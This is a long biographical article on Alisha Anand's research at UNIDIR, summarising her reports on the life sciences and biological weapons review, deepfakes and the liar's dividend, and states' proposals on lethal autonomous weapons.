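# Alisha Anand's career and research at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)

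## Education, early posts and years at UNIDIR

Alisha Anand worked as a researcher on international security at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva from 2020 or a little earlier until about early 2023. She wrote or co-wrote at least five reports there, on biology, deepfakes (fake video, images, sound or text generated by AI), weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and the principles that governments have adopted for responsible AI. In most of them she set out what states or conference speakers had argued, without arguing for a position of her own. Nearly everything public about her career comes from the short author notes in these reports.

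### The institute and its funders

UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute inside the UN, dating from 1980. The General Assembly created it to do independent research on disarmament, arms control and international security, according to UNIDIR's annual report for 2020. The UN Secretary-General appoints the director, and a board of diplomats and academics oversees the budget and the plan of work, according to UNIDIR's description of its governance. The institute is small by UN standards. *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists 77 full-time positions and 132 publications for 2025. The staff also brief diplomats, teach courses and host meetings, some of them private.

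Anand belonged to the Security and Technology Programme, which UNIDIR launched in 2019. *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, an entry in UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal database, lists the programme's workstreams as cyber security, autonomous technologies and AI, and the security implications of emerging technologies. UNIDIR's *Security and Technology* page now also lists uncrewed systems. Researchers in the programme study how new technologies could affect relations between states, and they bring diplomats, engineers, companies and academics together to discuss them. Two of Anand's reports came out of the Innovations Dialogue, a conference series held for this purpose.

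UNIDIR is funded almost entirely by voluntary contributions. Its revenue in 2025 was $12.7 million, of which the UN's regular budget supplied $786,442 (about 6 per cent), mostly to pay the director and the executive officer. Most of the rest came from 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Donors tied 44 per cent of their contributions tightly to particular uses and 49 per cent loosely to programmes, and let UNIDIR decide how to spend the remaining 7 per cent.

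The programme had its own backers in Anand's time. Anand's *Life Sciences, International Security and Disarmament* (2020) lists them as Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft. Anand and Deng's *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (2023) adds Czechia and Italy and omits Norway.

UNIDIR states at the front of every one of these reports that the views are the "sole responsibility of the individual authors" and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR, its staff or its sponsors. It gives no reason there, but one is probably that member states disagree about most of what the institute studies, and researchers could publish little on autonomous weapons if 193 governments had to approve the text first. Another is probably that readers might mistake a document with the UN's name on the cover for UN policy.

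The sponsors also have interests of their own. Switzerland and New Zealand supported Anand and Puscas's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), and both had signed one of the six proposals it compares. Microsoft sells AI. These interests are relevant when reading the work, but they are not evidence that a funder shaped a finding. The disclaimer also does not mean that Anand wrote without supervision. She and Deng thank the head of the programme, Giacomo Persi Paoli, for "substantive input and guidance".

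UNIDIR's work often refers to confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as sharing information or giving notice, that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of misunderstanding. In the textbook example, a government tells its neighbours the date, place and size of a large military exercise some weeks ahead, so they are less likely to mistake the troop movements for the start of an invasion. This lowers the chance of a war that neither side wants, without requiring anyone to give up weapons.

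Newer versions apply the same idea to technology. States now keep a global directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. In 2025, UNIDIR helped run the directory's first simulation exercise, with more than 130 of these contacts from some 80 countries. Anand and Deng compared states' AI principles for a related reason, hoping that the comparison would increase transparency and trust between governments.

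### Education and work in India

Anand holds a master's degree in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School at Tufts University in Massachusetts, where she specialised in international security and international law. The degree prepares students for diplomacy and policy work rather than legal practice, but its legal content is relevant to her later paper on autonomous weapons, much of which concerns the laws of war. Her first degree, a BA with honours in Politics and International Studies from the University of Warwick in England, appears only in the note of December 2020. UNIDIR probably left it out of later notes for brevity.

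Before joining UNIDIR, Anand worked on non-proliferation and export controls at three Indian organisations: the Disarmament and International Security Affairs Division of the Ministry of External Affairs, the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), and the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce and Industry (FICCI). Non-proliferation aims to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles that carry them, from spreading to more states or to armed groups. Export controls are a common way of doing this.

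In a typical export control system, a government lists goods, software and know-how that could help someone build a weapon. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they also have civilian uses. A fermenter, for instance, can grow the ingredients of a vaccine or a culture of anthrax. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad applies for a licence and declares who the buyer is and how they will use it. Officials then grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse.

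When only a few countries made such goods, suppliers could choose their customers on political grounds. Global trade made that harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a US think tank, described the newer idea of "strategic trade controls" as an attempt to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction while keeping legitimate trade in sensitive goods moving. These aims conflict in almost every licence decision.

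India's list goes by the acronym SCOMET, for special chemicals, organisms, materials, equipment and technologies. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2026) gives a fair idea of how routine most of the work is, with its policies on repeat orders, items sent abroad for demonstration and reports due after export. India also coordinates its controls with other suppliers. As a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations recounts, it has joined three of the four main groups for this purpose:

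- the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and dual-use technology
- the Australia Group, for materials and equipment that could go into chemical and biological weapons
- the Missile Technology Control Regime

It has applied to join the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Anand's employers had different relationships to this system. The foreign ministry's division handles India's positions in disarmament and non-proliferation diplomacy. MP-IDSA is a defence and security think tank in New Delhi, funded by the defence ministry. It also hosts government discussions. The programme for MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in the Military Domain and Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes a three-day seminar that the defence and foreign ministries held there in January 2025. Anand had left Indian policy work for Geneva years earlier, and the seminar's topic had by then become her subject.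 FICCI is a business association whose members include the sort of company that has to apply for export licences. So on paper, at least, Anand had worked both with officials who make policy on sensitive trade and with a body that represents firms subject to it.

It is unclear how much weight to give these posts, because UNIDIR's notes include no job titles, dates or description of her work beyond the phrase about non-proliferation and export controls. They could have been staff jobs, short contracts or internships, and UNIDIR may not have listed them in the order she held them.

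Export controls are an attempt to govern technology that is both useful and dangerous, and Anand's later reports on biology and AI deal with the same difficulty. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli's *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2021), a study for members of the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, lists the undermining of export controls as a possible effect of advances in biology.

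### From Programme Assistant to Associate Researcher

Anand's first documented title at UNIDIR was Programme Assistant. The note of December 2020 describes the job as "operational and research support" to all of the programme's workstreams, though she was already the sole author of a conference report. By the time of the biological weapons study in 2021 she was a Research Assistant, and she still had that title in Anand and Bianco's *Deepfakes, Trust & International Security* (2021). The first version of the autonomous weapons paper, in July 2022, lists her as Associate Researcher, as does the brief on AI principles of February 2023. An updated version of the weapons paper, Anand and Puscas's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), came out three months later and uses the past tense, saying that she "was an Associate Researcher".

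| Date | Report | Post | Field of work in the author note |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Anand, on the life sciences | Programme Assistant | Support to all workstreams |
| 2021 | Revill and colleagues, on the Biological Weapons Convention | Research Assistant | None given |
| December 2021 | Anand and Bianco, on deepfakes | Research Assistant | New and emerging technologies, arms control, international security |
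| July 2022 | Anand and Puscas, on autonomous weapons | Associate Researcher | New and emerging technologies, arms control, international security |
| February 2023 | Anand and Deng, on AI principles | Associate Researcher | Security implications of new technologies; technology governance, particularly of AI |
| May 2023 | Anand and Puscas, updated paper on autonomous weapons | "was an Associate Researcher" | As in February, in the past tense |

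These dates are only approximate, because author notes are written weeks or months before a report comes out and can keep an old title by oversight. Anand was certainly an Associate Researcher by July 2022, but the December 2021 note is weaker evidence that she was still a Research Assistant that month. She probably left the post between February and May 2023, though the February note could also have been slightly out of date. The past tense in the May note looks deliberate, since the note on her co-author Ioana Puscas, on the same page, is in the present tense.

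UNIDIR's notes do not include the date Anand joined the programme. She joined no earlier than 2019, when it began, and no later than December 2020. She had probably joined by the summer of 2020, because she wrote up a conference held on 20 and 21 August that year.

An Associate Researcher at UNIDIR appears to rank below a Researcher and a Senior Researcher, and well below the heads of programmes. Anand's co-authors changed along with her titles. In 2021 she was the junior member of a team with two programme leads, James Revill and Persi Paoli, and by 2023 she was first author on a brief with Harry Deng, a Graduate Professional. These titles are not ranks in the UN civil service. UNIDIR now hires all its researchers on individual contractor agreements through the UN Office for Project Services, and keeps UN staff contracts for heads and deputy heads of programmes and core institutional posts.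 Anand's own contract type is not on record.

UNIDIR first mentioned AI in its descriptions of Anand's expertise in February 2023, when she had been writing about it for more than a year. Its reports of December 2021, on AI-generated media, and July 2022, on autonomous weapons, both described her expertise in the same words, as new and emerging technologies, arms control and international security. In February 2023 UNIDIR dropped "arms control" and gave her focus as technology governance, "particularly in the field of artificial intelligence". The new wording probably reflects work she was already doing, and it may not mark a change of job.

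The notes are short professional biographies, of the kind that authors usually supply themselves, and whole sentences are repeated unchanged from one to the next. Six notes that name the same three Indian employers are therefore closer to one source than to six independent ones, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

The record of Anand's career ends in May 2023. As of May 2026, UNIDIR's list of people in the programme had 34 names, including Persi Paoli, now Head of Programme, and Puscas, now a Senior Researcher, but not Anand. There is no record of why she left or what she did next. Other people share her name, so a later job or article under it cannot safely be attributed to her unless something links it to her years at UNIDIR.

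## Reports on biology and deepfakes, 2020 to 2021

Anand's earliest known report covers a conference on how advances in biology could affect biological weapons and the efforts to prevent them. UNIDIR held the conference, its second Innovations Dialogue, online in August 2020. The title on the cover is *Life Sciences, International Security and Disarmament*, but UNIDIR's website lists the report as *The 2020 Innovations Dialogue Conference Report*. In an earlier paper from the programme, *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences* (2020), Warmbrod, Revill and Connell thank Anand and five others for their "inputs".

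### The life sciences report

By 2020 researchers could read an organism's DNA cheaply, edit the sequence on a computer and order the edited version from a company that prints DNA. The speakers expected large benefits from these tools, and cited as an early example a COVID-19 test that used the gene-editing technique CRISPR and gave a result in 20 minutes. They also worried that the tools would let more people try to make a weapon. Anand sorted the risks by whether they arose in creating, producing or delivering a biological agent.

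In her account of gene editing, Anand returns to export controls, which she had worked on in India. Most control lists name whole organisms, but gene editors work with parts of organisms. A virus that is on no list can carry genes almost identical to those of a listed one, which makes it unclear whether those genes need a licence. The company that sells them often has to decide. Many DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers, though Anand notes that buyers can get around the screening. She writes that controls should cover any part that does the same job as a listed one, whatever organism it comes from. This is sensible in principle but probably hard to apply, because an exporter who can easily look up a virus's name may need an expert to determine what a gene does.

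On production, the speakers discussed amateur biology and "cloud labs", where robots run experiments that customers order over the internet. More than 100 community labs had opened since 2010. Labs in the United States and Europe agreed on a code of conduct in 2011, but people working alone in garages do not have to follow it or tell anyone what they are doing. The problem with cloud labs is that the company may not know what experiment it is running. In 2020 the industry was still small enough for staff to check customers by hand. On delivery, the speakers discussed nanotechnology, which could carry drugs into cells more efficiently and might do the same for toxic agents.

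The governance panel preferred to adapt existing rules and add voluntary ones rather than write a new treaty for every invention. One voluntary option was a code of conduct like the one chemists wrote for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anand adds, in a single sentence, that the biological weapons treaty could also benefit from verification and on-site inspections, which would be a far bigger step than a code of conduct.

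Anand's footnotes credit most sections to particular speakers or panels, so it is hard to tell which recommendations she held herself. The report is better evidence of what the speakers thought in 2020 than of how well the technology worked. The overview of genetics, for example, rests on a keynote by Andrew Hessel, president of the biotechnology company Humane Genomics, and one of its examples of a beneficial use is the company's own work on viruses that kill cancer cells.

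One of its suggestions was that members of the Biological Weapons Convention should review new science together. Until then, each government had been responsible for its own review. Anand's next report was about how a joint review could work.

### A science review for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of biological weapons. It defines a weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of germs, so a microbe that nobody could have made in 1972 is still banned if someone makes it for hostile use.

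Revill and colleagues argue that the treaty needs scientific advice even though its ban is so broad, because new science can change how useful biological weapons look to a government or improve the detection of outbreaks without creating any gap in the law. Biotechnology research also spread between 1990 and 2018, as the number of countries publishing academic articles on it rose from 31 to 113 and the number of institutions from 298 to 3,993.

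The treaty's members must take new science into account at their review conferences, which they normally hold every five years. They also held annual expert meetings, but they fixed the topics up to five years ahead and seldom discussed them in technical depth. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the equivalent body for chemical weapons, has a scientific advisory board of 25 people and a director-general who sends it questions. The biological treaty had a support unit of three people and no director-general. Argentina had proposed a system of "periodic evaluation" as early as 1980.

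Revill, who led UNIDIR's programme on weapons of mass destruction, had written his doctorate on the evolution of this treaty. Persi Paoli had spent 14 years as an officer in the Italian Navy and then worked at RAND Europe, a research institute. The three authors do not say who did which part of the work.

The team reviewed 20 science advisory bodies outside the treaty, including those of the OPCW, the European Union and the World Health Organization. They interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies; the interviews they cite date from March and April 2020. They also read states' past proposals and sent an anonymous survey to all 183 members of the treaty, following up by email and telephone. Forty-two states answered. A few sent conflicting answers from different departments, and the team asked them to agree on one.

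Of the 42 respondents, 39 called a review mechanism "essential" or "important". The other three were less supportive, and the reported reasons were that such a body was not justified while the treaty had no verification, or before it had a mechanism for international cooperation. Respondents were more divided on who should take part. Of the 41 who answered that question, 23 preferred a limited number of participants, 12 preferred open-ended participation, and six had some other view.

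Regional groups also disagreed about what the body was for. Sixteen of 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned group, which consists mostly of developing countries, thought it important for the body to consider international cooperation. Only seven of 16 in the Western group agreed.

The authors warn that the results are "not a statistically significant representation" of all 183 members. They do not explain why, but only 23 per cent of members replied. Governments that cared about the idea were probably more likely to answer, so the true level of support could be well below 39 in 42. The Western group supplied 17 of the replies and the Non-Aligned group 18, although the Non-Aligned group has far more members. Even a perfect survey would be a poor guide to the outcome, because the treaty's members decide by consensus and a few opponents can block a proposal.

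The study ends with three models:

| | Limited | Open-ended | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 to 30 experts nominated by states | One or two experts from any state that wishes to send them | An open meeting of experts, then a committee of 20 |
| Meetings each year | One week and three days, in Geneva | One week, in Geneva | One week for the open meeting, three days for the committee |
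| Main advantage | Stable members who get to know the treaty | Wider expertise, and every state can take part | Wide expertise, with a small group to write the advice |
| Main weakness | Too few people to cover every field | Harder to organise, with many newcomers to the treaty | The most steps to organise |
| Estimated annual cost | $405,090, or $329,630 with one meeting | $319,030 | $399,873 |

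In the hybrid model, the open meeting would examine the science and an official from the support unit would write a factual report on it. The committee would then turn the report into short briefings and, where it could, recommendations. The authors point out that the limited and open-ended models might differ less in practice than on paper, because a small board would need temporary working groups to cover more subjects and many states would never send anyone to an open meeting.

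The open-ended model looks cheapest partly because its estimate excludes what states would pay for their own experts and includes travel for only 20 people from poorer countries. None of the estimates covers interpretation. The cost of a week in Geneva for those 20 people is also slightly inconsistent, at $82,400 in the open-ended budget and $77,400 in the hybrid one. The paper describes the figures as illustrative. Its broader point, that many states would pay less than $100 a year if members shared the cost on the usual scale, does not depend on such details.

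The largest single cost in all three models is a new full-time post in the treaty's support unit, at $188,580. The unit was a partner in the project, as was Germany, which had proposed its own expert forum in 2019. But there was also independent support for more staff. Most interviewees stressed the need for a good secretariat, and 17 of 40 survey respondents chose a full-time post, the most popular option.

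The authors hoped that states would agree on a mechanism at the next review conference. That conference, held in 2022, set up a Working Group on seven topics, including science and technology, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a long-running series of daily reports on the treaty's meetings. CBW Events also recorded that the conference encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but the group missed that date.

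CBW Events reported that in August 2026 delegates agreed on wording about the topics for a "Review Group", the composition of a smaller "Reporting Committee", and temporary working groups. They had not settled how to appoint the mechanism's leaders, and they postponed a related question about consensus. The combination of a Review Group and a Reporting Committee resembles the hybrid model in the 2021 study, but delegates may not have taken it from there. During the same session, UNIDIR held an event, *Designing a science and technology advisory mechanism for the BWC* (2026), that drew lessons from comparable bodies, much as the study had.

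None of the agreed wording is binding yet. If states do not accept the whole document, they can go back on parts they had agreed to, as CBW Events explained earlier in the year. One of the hardest disputes is over transfer controls, where some states want easier access to biological materials and technology and others want to keep their right to refuse transfers. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported that the group had five negotiating days left after the August session before the 2027 review conference. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess new science, The Brussels Times (2026) reported.

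Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli wrote in 2021 that a mechanism was unlikely to win consensus unless it was part of a wider package that offered something to every state. Five years later, most of the open questions about the mechanism itself look solvable, and whether states agree to it depends largely on the rest of the package.

### Deepfakes and trust

Anand wrote the December 2021 deepfakes report with Belén Bianco, a Graduate Professional who had earlier represented Argentina in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The report covers the third Innovations Dialogue, which had 20 speakers of 15 nationalities and nearly 1,000 participants, in Geneva and online. Bianco later helped with the 2023 brief on AI principles.

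People have doctored photographs for political ends since long before computers. Anand and Bianco give four reasons why deepfakes are a bigger change than earlier tools such as Photoshop:

- AI can imitate a person's face and voice more realistically than older methods could.
- It can invent scenes and people that never existed, as well as alter real footage.
- It works on video, sound and text as well as still images.
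- Easy-to-use apps are putting it within reach of people with no technical skill.

Wider access probably matters most for security. Skilled forgers could always deceive people, but there were few of them and their work was slow. In 2021 the most convincing deepfakes still came mainly from governments and other well-funded groups. The authors expected that to change, and by 2025 consumer tools could make realistic video from a short written description.

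The report includes a forecast that 90 to 95 per cent of online video would be synthetic by the end of the decade. Anand and Bianco attribute it to "experts", but their footnote cites only the keynote by Nina Schick, director of the firm Tamang Ventures. The forecast should therefore be credited to Schick. Anand and Bianco repeated it without testing it, and they do not say how Schick reached it.

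The forecast still has about four years to run, and it is hard to check because there appears to be no reliable count of synthetic video across the internet. The result would also depend on whether one counts videos uploaded or videos watched, and on how much AI editing makes a video "synthetic". The report's figures show fast growth but not a share of the total. Users of Reface, a face-swapping app, had made over 3 billion videos in 18 months, but many of those may never have gone online. The detection company Sensity found that the number of deepfake videos was doubling every six months, without a figure for all video to compare it with. Better tools since 2021 make a large rise plausible, but they do not show that the share is close to 90 per cent.

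Even if Schick is right, most of that video need not be deceptive. Anand and Bianco define deepfakes as malicious synthetic media and stress that the technology has good uses in education, healthcare and entertainment. But they depart from this definition by calling Reface a "deepfake application", so a reader could easily take the forecast to mean that nearly all video will soon be deceptive.

In the report, Anand and Bianco also discuss the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. Raising enough doubt may let the liar escape blame, even without making a deepfake or persuading everyone. Anand and Bianco mention claims that the video of George Floyd's death was a deepfake. Few people believed these claims, but Anand and Bianco doubt that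 the public will be as sure about such cases in ten years.

Their section on security covers influence campaigns, cybercrime, military decisions and law enforcement. In 2019 criminals allegedly used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice, and an employee transferred more than €200,000 to them. A parent in a custody dispute submitted fake audio to discredit the father. The military examples are mostly hypothetical. A fake report that one nuclear power had put its forces on high alert could lead another to do the same, and fake satellite images could mislead commanders or make a country appear to have broken an arms control agreement. A country that had broken one could dismiss genuine images as fake.

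These scenarios are plausible, and researchers had already shown that AI could make synthetic satellite images. But governments have other ways to check an alarming video, such as their own satellites and direct contact with the other side. The danger is greatest when they have only minutes to do so. The authors acknowledge that few public examples of large-scale harm existed. Most victims so far had been individuals, particularly women whose faces appeared in fake pornography without their consent.

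Anand and Bianco say the main responses to deepfakes include detection, provenance tools, regulation and teaching people to judge media more critically. Detection software looks for traces that AI leaves in a file. Forgers can learn to remove those traces, and Anand and Bianco note that some countries will be much better at detection than others. Provenance tools attach to a file a record of where it came from and how it has been edited. They are the more promising answer to the liar's dividend because they help an honest source show that a recording is real, but plenty of genuine footage will have no such record.

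One speaker cited research suggesting that people who engage with deepfakes on social media become sceptical of all kinds of information. A media education campaign that only warns the public about fakes could therefore make honest evidence easier to dismiss.

The authors found that national and regional rules were emerging, but that no multilateral framework on international security explicitly covered synthetic media. They suggested that states start with joint education and threat assessment, then perhaps develop international guidelines for responsible use and norms against malicious use. Their model was a toolkit on responsible AI for police forces, which INTERPOL was developing with a UN crime research institute.

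## Comparing states' proposals on autonomous weapons, 2022 to 2023

Anand and Puscas wrote her next paper for diplomats in talks on autonomous weapons, which the UN calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It compared rival proposals for rules from several groups of governments. They published it in July 2022 and an updated edition in May 2023.

### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members add a protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. Their 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a common example of banning a weapon before anyone has used it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the laser protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*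 (2026), a Japanese news report.

States discuss LAWS in the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a meeting of governments that is open to every party and decides by consensus. The consensus rule slows progress, but it also keeps the countries most likely to build these weapons in the talks.

In December 2021 the convention's members told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group could therefore discuss a new protocol but did not have to negotiate one. According to its report, GGE on LAWS (2022), the group met for a week in March 2022 and another in July, and its chair, Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, held informal meetings in between.

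UNIDIR held a roundtable on the proposals on 30 May, between the two sessions. New Zealand and Switzerland sponsored it. Anand and Ioana Puscas, UNIDIR's researcher on AI, drafted the comparison as a background paper. The two do not say who did which part of the work.

### How Anand and Puscas compared the proposals

The 2022 edition covers six proposals. Anand and Puscas chose ten themes that recurred in the proposals and the group's earlier discussions, such as human control and legal review. For each theme, they made a table and copied the relevant wording from every proposal into it. They then compared the entries to find shared language, similar views and differences. Some passages appear in more than one table because the themes overlap.

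The 2022 edition ends with open questions for the July session, such as which criteria would make a weapon illegal in all circumstances. The 2023 edition has no such list. It adds five documents and an eleventh theme, on the potential benefits of autonomy. One of the five, from Chile and Mexico, replaced an earlier text that Brazil had also sponsored, so the total was ten proposals, not eleven.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Outcome they wanted |
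|---|---|---|
| Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument | Chile and Mexico | A binding treaty with bans and regulations |
| Roadmap | Ten, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines | Talks on a new binding protocol |
| Protocol VI | Eight, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines | A binding protocol, already drafted in seven articles |
| Signpost Paper | 23, including Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland | Bans on some weapons and limits on others |
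| China Working Paper | China | A ban on "unacceptable" weapons and regulation of the rest |
| Group Working Paper | Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden | Consensus on combining bans with regulation |
| Outline | France and Germany | A framework that states carry out nationally |
| Principles and Good Practices | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | Non-binding principles |
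| IHL Document | United Kingdom | A non-binding manual on existing law |
| Russia Working Paper | Russia | Application of existing law, with training and other support |

These ten documents represent fewer than ten separate positions, because many governments sponsored more than one. The documents have 38 sponsors between them. All ten sponsors of the Roadmap also signed the Signpost Paper, so the "common ground" that Anand and Puscas report between those two is largely the same governments repeating their positions. Anand and Puscas list the sponsors of each document but do not discuss the overlap. India, Israel and Turkey sponsored none of the ten.

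### Agreement on the law and disagreement on a treaty

All the sponsors accepted, at least implicitly, that international humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons. In seven of the ten documents they named its three main rules for attacks:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians from combatants and aim only at military targets.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
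- Precautions: they must take whatever practical steps they can to spare civilians.

States disagreed about whether international humanitarian law is enough. Chile and Mexico argued that it was written on the assumption that a human would make the value judgements at the moment of using force. Proportionality is the clearest case, because someone has to weigh civilian lives against a military gain, and there is no formula for that. A weapon that selects its own target may strike long after the last human judgement. Other governments replied that the law already prohibits any weapon that cannot comply with it, so a new treaty saying this would add nothing.

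All sides could therefore accept that weapons that cannot be used lawfully must not be used. This principle is nearly a tautology, and a government can fully agree with it while opposing a treaty.

In the 2023 edition, Anand and Puscas write that a "two-tier approach" was gaining widespread support. Under this approach, states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. Anand and Puscas count seven of the ten documents as calling for new law. That is probably too many, because the count includes the French and German Outline, which their own summary describes as measures for states to implement at the national level.

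China's version of the approach would ban very little. It listed five features of an unacceptable weapon:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it after launch.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China wrote that the list was not exhaustive, but it reserved its strongest condemnation for weapons with all five features. If a weapon needs all five to fall under the ban, adding an off switch would make it acceptable. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could neither stop nor aim, so such a ban would barely restrict China and other military powers.

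Sponsors also disagreed about which activities a ban should cover. Russia wrote only about use. The United States and its five partners covered development as well, and the sponsors of the Roadmap and Protocol VI wanted to add production, possession and transfer. Under a ban on use alone, a country could stockpile and export the weapons.

Some governments proposed the same measures but with different legal force. The Signpost sponsors wanted binding limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. The United States and its partners listed the same limits as possible ways to reduce risk. A commander who ignored one of them would break a rule under the Signpost approach, but under the American approach would only depart from good practice, unless the attack was unlawful for another reason.

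States agreed more on accountability. In most of the documents, governments wrote that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force and cannot pass that responsibility to a machine. They differed on how early in a weapon's development accountability should begin. Russia assigned responsibility to the officer concerned and to whoever programs the system or orders its use, whereas the sponsors of Protocol VI also wanted accountability for design and manufacture. The seven European states behind the Group Working Paper proposed reviews after an attack, ways to report violations, and investigations and prosecutions. The 2023 text on this theme repeats the 2022 count of five proposals with explicit views, even though it also describes views in several of the new ones, so the paper's individual passages are more reliable than its totals.

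Most of the sponsors supported legal reviews, in which a government checks that a new weapon is lawful before its forces use it. Some tied this duty to Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and its partners did not, perhaps because the United States has never ratified that protocol. The United Kingdom asked whether a weapon that uses machine learning would need a second review. The question matters because software that keeps learning in the field may no longer behave like the version the lawyers approved. The Signpost sponsors considered reviews useful but insufficient.

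The eleventh theme draws on only two documents, from Russia and China. Russia argued that machines do not act out of revenge or panic and could make fewer mistakes than soldiers, which would protect civilians. China emphasised survival on the battlefield and less dependence on human operators. Both arguments assume that the weapon works as intended. The theme covers only what states chose to write in these papers, so other governments may also have seen benefits in autonomy. The United States, for example, made a similar argument about protecting civilians in November 2026.

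### Human control in three proposals

The comparison is most useful on the theme of human control. Nearly every government said it wanted humans to stay in control, but the tables show how differently they worded this.

The 23 Signpost sponsors used the plain term "human control". They considered weapons that select and engage targets without any human control to be unlawful and ethically questionable, and they wanted people to be able to step in and switch a weapon off in time.

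France and Germany referred to "appropriate" or "sufficient" human control. They would ban only weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command. They accepted that a machine could do some of the calculations for identifying a target, up to the point of engagement.

The United States and its partners preferred "human command and control". They opposed weapons designed to conduct attacks for which no human command would be responsible, and they wanted commanders to be able to anticipate and control the effects of an attack as the law requires.

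These similar phrases could lead to different answers in practice. Suppose a commander sends a drone over a desert for two hours to destroy any enemy radar it finds, and no human approves the individual strikes. The American wording would probably allow this, because the commander ordered the mission and answers for it. France and Germany would probably not ban the drone either, because it has a commander and limits on time and place, but their phrase about the point of engagement leaves it unclear whether a person must approve each strike. Under the Signpost wording, the answer depends on whether choosing the area, time and type of target in advance counts as control. If it does, the drone could be lawful within limits; otherwise it would be banned.

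Brazil, Chile and Mexico had been stricter in their 2021 text, which said that target selection by algorithms alone never counts as human control. Anand and Puscas reported that sentence in 2022, but the 2023 comparison omits it and uses the newer text from Chile and Mexico instead.

Anand and Puscas warned readers about the contrast between the French and German position and the Signpost Paper, but they did not test the wording on a case like the drone or say which version was better. They called their analysis "descriptive in nature" and disclaimed "any value judgement" on the proposals. This was sensible for a background paper that diplomats from opposing camps had to share.

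Comparing texts can show that two governments chose the same words, but not that they mean the same thing or would accept the same rule. It also favours governments that write at length, a difficulty the authors acknowledge. A short paper may leave out a theme because its sponsors had nothing new to add. The comparison is most useful for finding what to ask a government next. The 2022 edition, which included a list of questions, suited that purpose better than the longer edition that replaced it.

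### What became of the proposals

The convention's members did not adopt any of the ten proposals outright. In November 2022 they extended the group's mandate and asked it to "intensify" its work on the proposals. A year later they gave it the more specific task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in the official report CCW (2025). Governments on both sides could accept this phrase because an "instrument" could be a treaty or a voluntary document.

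The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, merged states' ideas into a single draft and revised it as they talked. As of December 2025, states had agreed only provisionally on parts of the draft, and no part would be final until they agreed on all of it (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The convention's annual meeting that year did little to help. Delegates skipped the general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. Delegates did schedule two more sessions, for March and for August to September 2026.

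Days before the last session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for immediate negotiations on a binding treaty. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its elements by consensus. Much of the content had appeared in the 2022 proposals, including a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, duration and area, and a statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines. States also agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which they had not done in 2022. It covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excludes cases where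 the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing. The drone searching for any radar would therefore be covered, but a drone sent to hit one known radar at a set time would not.

This description is closer to the 2022 paper from the United States and its partners than to the Roadmap. The Americans and their partners had also focused on lethal force and on whether the operator picks specific targets beforehand, while the Roadmap's sponsors had argued that lethality should not be part of the definition.

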